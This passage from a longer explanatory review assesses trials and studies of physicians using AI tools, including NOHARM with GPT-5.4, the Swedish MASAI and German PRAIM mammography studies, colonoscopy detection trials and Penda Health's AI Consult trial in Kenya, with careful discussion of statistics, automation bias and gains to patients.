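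Most of the relevant trials aren't designed to measure the effect of teaching physicians to use the models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* compares similarly trained doctors with and without access to ChatGPT-4o. A trial like this can show what the model adds for trained doctors, but to measure the effect of the training, researchers would have to train only some of the doctors.

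### NOHARM and newer models

GPT-4 is now a very old model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced 100 cases for measuring how harmful medical advice could be. In April 2026, they used these cases to test 101 attending physicians with GPT-5.4.

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a generalist writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Each case has a list of about 40 things a physician might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every item from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). A plan's score then depends on its precision, which is the share of its recommendations that the experts approved, and its recall, which is the share of the approved actions that it included:

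score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Severe items count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate items eight times as much. If a case calls for one vital test, one moderately important drug and one minor piece of advice, a plan with only the test has perfect precision and a recall of 24/33, so it scores 84%. A plan with only the drug and the advice scores 43%.

Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of these conditions:

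- conventional resources, with no AI
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- anything they liked, including commercial medical AI products

The physicians scored significantly higher under both conditions that allowed AI. This is good evidence of augmentation, because each physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order. But the gain was modest, and physicians with AI scored below the leading models alone on the same cases, so there was no synergy.

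Many physicians made little use of the AI. The chat logs contain messages from 72 of the 101, who sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages made no measurable difference to the score. Plans written with AI scored much higher than plans written without it, but physicians chose when to use it. Those who used it may have been more diligent, or may have used it on different kinds of cases. Wu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

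Even the physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 left out many of its appropriate recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculated that if these physicians had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. This is more impressive than a similar gain from two mammogram readers who recall a woman whenever either one flags her, because this score also falls when a plan includes bad recommendations. The physicians evidently contributed things the model had missed.

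But in that comparison, GPT-5.4 answered only the questions the physicians chose to ask. General-purpose models scored higher in the same study when the prompt asked for a complete plan. The combined plans might not have beaten a better-prompted GPT-5.4, so they show potential for synergy but don't establish it.

Like the 2023 rubric, this one favours thoroughness. The language model that marked the plans often counted a step as missing if it was implied but not stated, and physicians writing to a colleague often leave out obvious steps. Real omissions can still harm people, however, and they made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors. Following the AI's advice and doing nothing else could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing at all.

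*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) found a larger gain with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases between them, read the model's plan for each, and then revised their own. The share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30% to 60% on specialist cases. The revisions raised the grade of 51 plans and lowered the grade of six.

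No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from simply reconsidering them. Gemini models also wrote the cases, using a medical reference work, and graded the answers. There is also no sign that physicians with AI did better than AI alone. The weakest Gemini model in the study followed guidelines in about 72% of 3,200 similar cases, slightly more often than the physicians did with AI help.

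Neither study accounts for the resources a longer plan would require. The NOHARM raters were told to consider only medical harm to the patient. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that a model can freely list one more test, while a clinic has to ration tests and referrals. Some of the omissions these rubrics count against physicians may be good judgement about what can wait until the next visit.

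### Advice that works indirectly

Physicians can also make use of bad advice without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI, which is not a language model, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under different combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

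In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's choices looked better overall than the original clinicians' choices, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult written cases for which a panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, where they saw none.

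| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was usually not optimal, but physicians who saw it did far better than the AI and apparently better than physicians with no advice. Outperforming both would be synergy, but the difference from unaided physicians was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077). Unaided physicians already did better than the AI on these cases, and in the pooled experiments synergy was most common when humans had that advantage.

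When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug dose with a different amount of fluid, in 39% of decisions, up from 26% without advice. These choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the recommendation. When the recommendation was good, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment fell from 49% to 21%. Physicians therefore adjusted bad advice more than good advice, although they also accepted some bad recommendations outright.

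A physician choosing among 14 or more treatments can reject the AI's recommendation and still choose a different treatment because of it. Counting overrides would miss this effect. On a yes-or-no question, a physician who rejects the AI's answer has to give the opposite one. Sivaraman and colleagues think the advice prompted physicians to reassess the patient. Only seven participants wrote that it had made them think harder, though five of them were in the group that saw a single recommendation.

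### Wrong suggestions from language models

Deliberately adding errors to a model's advice is the cleanest way to measure the harm from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared physicians exposed to erroneous recommendations with physicians given error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the model, as they could at work. This design isolates the effect of the errors, but it can't show how the physicians would have done without a model.

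Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, made that other comparison using the AI's natural mistakes. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In 140 of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

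Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain for their first choice alone was smaller and not significant. Doctors with the assistant did not differ significantly from the assistant alone. Doctors without the assistant had no reference material, unlike the physicians in the 2023 trial, so they were easier to outperform. One of the three authors is at Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

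The software also generated suggestions in the background when doctors couldn't see them. This shows how often doctors would have made the same mistake by themselves:

| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor agreed, suggestion hidden | Doctor agreed, suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The totals in the top row assume that the assistant made a suggestion in every consultation. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement with it by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong, so the doctors don't seem to have distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. They did better overall because more of the suggestions were right than wrong. The numbers are small, and the increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

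Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised scores by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered them by 8 points on the easiest. This pattern is suspect because they rated a case as hard if doctors without the assistant got it wrong in the same experiment. Reusing results this way also exaggerated AI's benefit to weak readers in the chest X-ray experiment.

### Pooling answers without discussion

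All of these physicians could be misled by the model because they saw its answer before finalising their own. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, avoided this by collecting answers separately and having a program combine them. Theirs is the analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that the Max Planck Society publicised. It works like this:

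1. Physicians on an online platform, the Human Diagnosis Project, give ranked lists of diagnoses for 2,133 vignettes. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each list five diagnoses for the same cases.
2. A program matches every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same diagnosis.
3. A diagnosis gets one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The program multiplies these points by a weight, which depends on how accurate that model, or physicians as a group, had been on a separate set of cases.
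4. The program adds up the points and ranks the diagnoses.

Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists only a blood clot in the lung, and a model with a weight of 1.5 ranks pneumonia first and the clot second. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points. The clot gets 1.75 points, 1 from the physician and 0.75 from the model, so it ranks first in the combined list even though the model has the higher weight and ranked pneumonia first.

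*Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) had already used automatic matching to pool the answers of physicians alone, with ten diagnosticians for each of 1,333 cases. Zöller and colleagues found that adding the best model to a group of physicians improved the group more than adding another physician did. Adding physicians to the models also improved results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

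According to the published figures, physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, while the model with the fewest misses left it off in 34%. If the errors had been independent, an individual physician would have caught 51% of that model's misses, but the actual figure was about 30%. This corresponds to a substantial correlation of roughly 0.3 between their errors. Even so, at least one of the two listed the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, ten percentage points more than the model alone.

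The program used past cases with known answers to find weights that worked, which is one way around the no-free-lunch theorem. But this kind of synergy saves physicians no time, because someone has to diagnose every patient without AI. The method also produces a ranked list rather than a decision, so automation bias and under-reliance can both return if the treating physician reads the list before deciding.

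### Whether the gains survive stronger models

Augmentation has held up so far, since physicians still improved with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The synergy from pooling seems more fragile. Zöller and colleagues used models that missed at least a third of the diagnoses, and adding physicians helped the weakest models most. If a newer model misses only 10% and a physician still catches 30% of those misses, the physician can add at most three percentage points. To gain all three, the pooling formula would have to pick out those cases without overturning any of the model's correct answers. The 30% might also fall, because the cases that a strong model misses may be hard for everyone.

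Like physicians, a second language model can make different mistakes from the model it reviews. Wu and colleagues also had language models review medical plans. Scores rose by an average of 2.6 points more when a model reviewed another model's plan than when it reviewed its own, and teams that mixed models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work. A hospital could therefore get a useful second opinion from another model for very little money. As in the photograph-sorting experiment, a second model may complement the first less well than a person of equal accuracy would, but such a person will be harder to find as the models improve.

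The best argument that physicians will keep adding something is that vignettes leave out much of what a physician knows. Before a case is written up, someone has questioned and examined the patient and decided which details matter. The physician and the model then read the same few paragraphs. At the bedside, a physician may notice that the patient is too confused to describe the pain clearly, or learn from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago. The model can't use either fact unless somebody records it.

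## Randomised trials with patients

A written case can show that a physician gives a better answer with AI, but whether a patient gets better depends on several further steps. The clinician has to ask the right questions and type in the replies, the advice has to arrive in time, and the clinician has to act on it. The new treatment then has to work better than the one the patient would have had anyway. A written case would not reveal that advice arrives too late, as sometimes happened at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians there used to write up a visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so an AI comment on the prescription was not much use (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

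AI assistance can also work better in trials with patients than laboratory experiments suggest. Researchers who study automation bias use image sets with many AI mistakes. In a real clinic, such mistakes may be rare enough that the benefit of good advice outweighs the harm they cause. A randomised trial measures this net effect, because chance alone decides which patients or clinicians get the AI.

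Trials can measure process outcomes, which describe how clinicians gave care (such as whether the notes were complete or the diagnosis was correct), or patient outcomes, such as recovery, complications or death. Process outcomes are quicker and cheaper to measure, so there is far more evidence about them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, is the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report its final results. It worked like this:

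1. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in the Swedish screening programme to ordinary or AI-supported screening.
2. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe.
3. In the other group, an AI first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones.
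4. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists to check.
5. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
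|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with practically no more false alarms, and it needed 44% fewer readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, which works out to roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

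Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so ecancer's statement that AI reduces these cancers by 12% is too strong. The trial mainly aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method isn't worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, and the trial narrowly met it. Even an 18% increase would mean only about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

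The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so the excess of 65 needs explaining. Some of it may be chance. Some were probably slow-growing cancers that ordinary screening would have caught at a later round, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. All of these raise the measured sensitivity. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections alone would have raised it to about 78%.

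Some signs suggest that the earlier detection was useful. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59). The numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. As Sánchez points out, none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Interval cancers rose little, if at all, in the Swedish trial's AI group, which answers one worry from the reader studies. In the British experiment with a commercial AI, readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they worked alone. If that effect had dominated in Sweden, where most women in the AI group had only one radiologist to catch the AI's mistakes, interval cancers should have gone up. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI had given them a low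 score, but the cancers it helped them find seem to have made up for this.

MASAI can't show synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The results are consistent with two opposite possibilities. AI alone could have flagged thousands of healthy women, which would make the radiologists essential for clearing them. Or it could have found 350 cancers with no more false alarms, which would mean the radiologists made screening worse. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals", since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. That's true, but only because the researchers designed the trial that way, and it provides no evidence against replacing them either.

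MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, and the AI version changed both the number of readers and what they saw on the screen, so the trial is not quite a test of augmentation. It also had no group in which a single radiologist worked unaided, so nobody can tell how much the second reader was already contributing in low-risk cases. This hardly matters to a health service choosing between the two programmes, and the trial's results are a good reason to choose the AI version. The main reservation is that the trial covered only one AI system, one type of mammography machine and one country, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

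### Finding more polyps

Trials of AI in colonoscopy are more numerous and harder to interpret. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, small growths on the lining. The polyps of most concern are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The software analyses the video and highlights possible polyps as they appear. Researchers usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

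*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which the share of patients with at least one adenoma detected rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with AI. The average number found per patient rose from 0.78 to 0.98, or one more for every five patients. In some trials, each patient had two colonoscopies in a row to see what the first had missed, and the miss rate was 35% without AI and 16% with it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which covers 48 trials and 38,986 patients, also found higher detection with several products.

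This is solid evidence of augmentation on a process outcome. Synergy doesn't apply here because the software can't steer the camera and so can't do a colonoscopy alone. Not every trial found the effect. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a 2026 trial, the rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors in these trials also know whether the software is on, and they may look harder because someone is watching.

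The bigger problem is that the extra adenomas found with AI seem to be mostly the less worrying ones. In one early trial that Sánchez describes, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than a centimetre. Doctors call the more worrying growths advanced, usually because they are large or look abnormal under the microscope. ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports a pooled analysis in which AI made no difference to the number of advanced growths found. A 2026 trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, got the same result. Doctors found 1.41 adenomas per patient with AI and 1.20 without it, but for advanced adenomas the figures were 0.26 with AI and 0.24 without.

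A higher detection rate with AI may not mean fewer bowel cancers. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, but these doctors are probably careful and also find the large, flat growths that are easy to overlook. Software can raise the detection rate by pointing out tiny polyps, many of which would never have become dangerous. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths with AI. In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed the products one by one for NICE, the body that advises the English health service, and found no data on either outcome.

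Without such trials, Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, relied on a simulation of 100,000 people in their sixties over ten years. In the simulation, AI had little or no effect on bowel cancers, deaths or complications, though it may lead to more colonoscopies, since patients with adenomas often need another check sooner. Their guideline panel made a weak recommendation against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against it the same year, according to HealthDay's *AGA finds no clear evidence for or against AI assisted colonoscopy* (2025).

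A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how small adenomas grow, and ten years may be too short for the benefit of removing them to appear. After more than 40 trials, experts still have to guess whether the patients are better off. More trials of the same kind won't help, because they don't follow patients until some of them develop cancer. A trial that did would have to be enormous and run for many years.

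### AI Consult at Penda Health

Researchers have followed Penda Health's AI Consult from its early outputs to a randomised trial with patients, which is rare for a tool built on a language model. Penda's clinics rely on clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training and often can't consult a senior colleague. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what they type into a patient's record. In the first version, they had to press a button to get its comments.

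In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from that version, dating from July to September 2024. The panel thought 99% of the AI's responses were in line with local guidelines. It also found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (8%), most often an unsuitable drug. In 67 of those records, at least part of this advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. The panel also found safety problems in 547 of the notes that clinicians had written before asking the AI, and judged that the AI had reduced the risk in 118 cases. In 62% of all the records, the clinician changed nothing in response to the AI.

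Clinicians thus seemed to take up more than half of the harmful advice but used the AI to fix only about a fifth of the existing problems. These rates aren't quite comparable, because about a third of the harmful outputs left out an important possible diagnosis. If the clinician's final notes leave it out too, the clinician may have missed it even without the AI. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 67 cases were mistakes the AI caused. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm.

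For the second version, Penda made the AI run automatically. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell is one the clinician can choose to open, and a red alert pops up and stays until the clinician acknowledges it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to about half of its clinicians, chosen effectively at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had AI, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

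These are relative reductions. Based on the published figures, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from roughly 57% to 49%. The physicians on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this tends to make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

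A better reason for caution is that the panel saw only the notes. If a clinician examines a child properly but records only half of the examination, the visit looks worse than it was. An AI that prompts the clinician to record the rest makes the visit look better without changing the care. Errors fell most, by 32%, in history-taking and examination, where this effect should also be strongest.

The tool had little effect by itself, either. In the first month, clinicians with the AI left almost as many red alerts unresolved as it would have raised for colleagues who didn't have it. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the AI, and told them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%. The 16% and 13% come from this later period,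 so they measure the combined effect of the AI and the coaching.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and Penda had reached only about 39% of the patients. OpenAI paid for the study and several of its employees co-wrote it, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

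### The randomised trial in Kenya

That trial ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients in Penda's 16 clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because a clinician who learned something from the AI in one visit could apply it in a later visit without the AI. This is a cluster-randomised trial, with each clinician's patients forming a cluster.

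The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which clinicians had access to AI.

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The confidence interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

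How can an adjustment reverse the direction? The likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline it was 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, or patients who are more likely to come back, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whatever the AI does. Here is an invented example with two clinics, in which AI reduces failures at both:

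| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic and is preferable here. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, which fits this explanation. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could have affected the raw totals in a similar way.

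Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the AI did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. "Did not reduce" seems too strong, since the trial could neither establish a benefit nor rule one out. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so five per 1,000 would be around 2,000 fewer failures, for a tool that costs four US cents per visit to run. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very ambitious. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take four to five times as many patients.

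The 23% reduction in the odds of treatment failure is larger than the 13% to 16% reduction in errors, but much less certain, because treatment failures are rare and errors in notes are common. The three studies therefore don't show that the benefits shrink from advice to notes to patients' health.

### Why better notes may not help patients

The trial found clearer gains on process outcomes. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. These gains might not help patients much, for several reasons.

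Most patients in the trial would have recovered anyway. About 98% in each group had no treatment failure, and diagnosing a cold more precisely doesn't shorten it. For long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, the benefit of better care would take years to appear, but the trial measured outcomes for only two weeks.

The notes can also improve more than the care does. AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so a thorough plan in the notes doesn't prove that the clinician explained it or that the patient followed it. The researchers found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. But spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the AI cost to run.

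*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies from North America and Europe and found more consistent benefits for workflow than for patients. All four experimental studies had a high risk of bias. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so when a tool failed to help, it was unclear whether its advice was bad or clinicians had ignored it.

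### What clinicians did with red alerts

In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts, which warn of a serious problem in what the clinician has entered. The panel rated 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases (72%).

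This looks like under-reliance on a large scale, but only 232 clinicians ignored the AI's advice altogether. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses therefore came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. Most of them probably made one of the suggested changes and skipped the rest. For example, a clinician might add the missing blood pressure reading but leave the unnecessary antibiotic in place.

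The 72% applies only to visits where the AI had raised its most serious warning, not to the many visits without one. The panel also worked from records, while the clinician saw the patient and may have known that she couldn't afford the test or had already tried the drug, so some of what the panel called unjustified may have been sensible. "Safe and appropriate" is a lower standard than "correct", so the 92% can't be used as a measure of the AI's accuracy on its own.

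Even so, clinicians probably lacked good private reasons for not following the advice in most of the 716 cases. If so, the trial tested a weaker treatment than the AI's full advice, and the benefit might have been clearer had they followed more of it. Penda's coaching had already shown that clinicians' behaviour could change.

### Saving time

The patient trials give mixed evidence on whether AI frees up experts' time. In MASAI, readings fell by 44% because the programme dropped the second reader for most women. Downes and colleagues found that a colonoscopy may take a minute or two longer with AI. The doctor does everything as before and also checks the software's marks. At Penda, the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without AI.

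A trial reported in September 2026 found a much larger time saving, but it used written cases. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, ALLIANCE, by Johannes Knitza and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with their usual resources or with Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in Europe for medical use. Physicians with the AI took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

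Physicians who used Prof. Valmed were no more accurate than those who worked without AI. Their first diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, against 35.0%. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, so there was neither augmentation nor synergy. The physicians with AI included the right diagnosis in their top three more often (49.2% against 39.2%), but the difference was not significant. All three cases were rare diseases from published reports, and only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists, so the low scores are weak evidence of accuracy in ordinary practice. Three cases are also too few to show how the tool would perform on other diseases.

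The time saving is plausible, because the AI replaced a search through other sources. But the physicians' confidence rose by more percentage points than their accuracy. Before using Prof. Valmed, they gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 39% and were right 22% of the time. Afterwards they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time. With a real patient, a physician who is too sure of a diagnosis may not order the test that would have corrected it. The patient could then need several more visits, which would take longer than the two minutes saved at the first.

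## What deployed systems show over time

Once an AI is in routine use, researchers can observe far more patients than most trials enrol, over years and under the care of ordinary staff. They can also see how clinicians change as they get used to the AI. But clinicians often choose when to use it, and if they use it mainly for easy cases, a comparison of cases with and without AI will partly measure how easy the cases were.

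### AI in the German screening programme

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on the PRAIM project in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The project covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

In Germany, two radiologists read every screening mammogram independently. If either is suspicious, a consensus conference with a senior colleague decides whether to recall the woman. At the PRAIM sites, each radiologist could read an examination in the usual software or in a viewer with AI. The viewer came from the company Vara, where some of the researchers worked. It had two AI features:

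- The "normal" label: the AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before opening the images.
- The safety net: the AI picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists first read these without help. If they found nothing wrong, an alert marked the suspicious area and asked them to look again.

The AI gave no opinion on the remaining examinations, about 42%.

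Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same number of women either way.

The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how often the radiologists were right.

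More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Its detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. PRAIM therefore leaves the same doubt about overdiagnosis as the Swedish MASAI trial. PRAIM's 2025 results also don't include interval cancers, which MASAI counted.

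PRAIM can't show synergy, because the AI never worked alone. But the researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, reading those examinations led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

### How radiologists' choices distorted the comparison

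Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer couldn't zoom in on all four images at once for much of the study, and because notes made in one viewer didn't display properly in the other at consensus conferences. As a result, 59% of examinations in the AI group had the normal tag, compared with 53% in the other group. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

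They first estimated p, the probability that an examination would be read with AI, based on which two radiologists read it and whether it was tagged normal. Each examination read with AI then counted as 1 − p, and each one read without AI as p. Suppose a pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 80 of every 100 examinations tagged normal. Each of the 80 counts as 0.2 and each of the other 20 counts as 0.8, so both groups add up to 16. Pairs who almost always or almost never used the AI hardly affect the result.

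| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and reversed the difference in recalls, probably because radiologists who recall more women also used the AI more. The results depend heavily on this adjustment, which can't correct for choices based on anything other than the tag and the pair of readers. For example, a radiologist might have noticed something odd in an image and switched to the software with the better zoom.

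To check for bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. They found an "effect" of 0.8%, which they interpreted as no remaining bias. But the interval ran from about −10% to 12%, so there could still be a bias more than half the size of the main result. The randomized MASAI trial is stronger evidence that AI increased detection, because it also found more cancers with AI.

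PRAIM also offers limited evidence on whether the normal tag made radiologists less careful. Among examinations the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group, where they worked without the AI viewer. We would expect a lower rate in the AI group if the tag made them less careful, but they sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference in both groups, so they don't seem to have stopped looking. The detection rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and self-selection also affects them.

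### The Polish colonoscopy study

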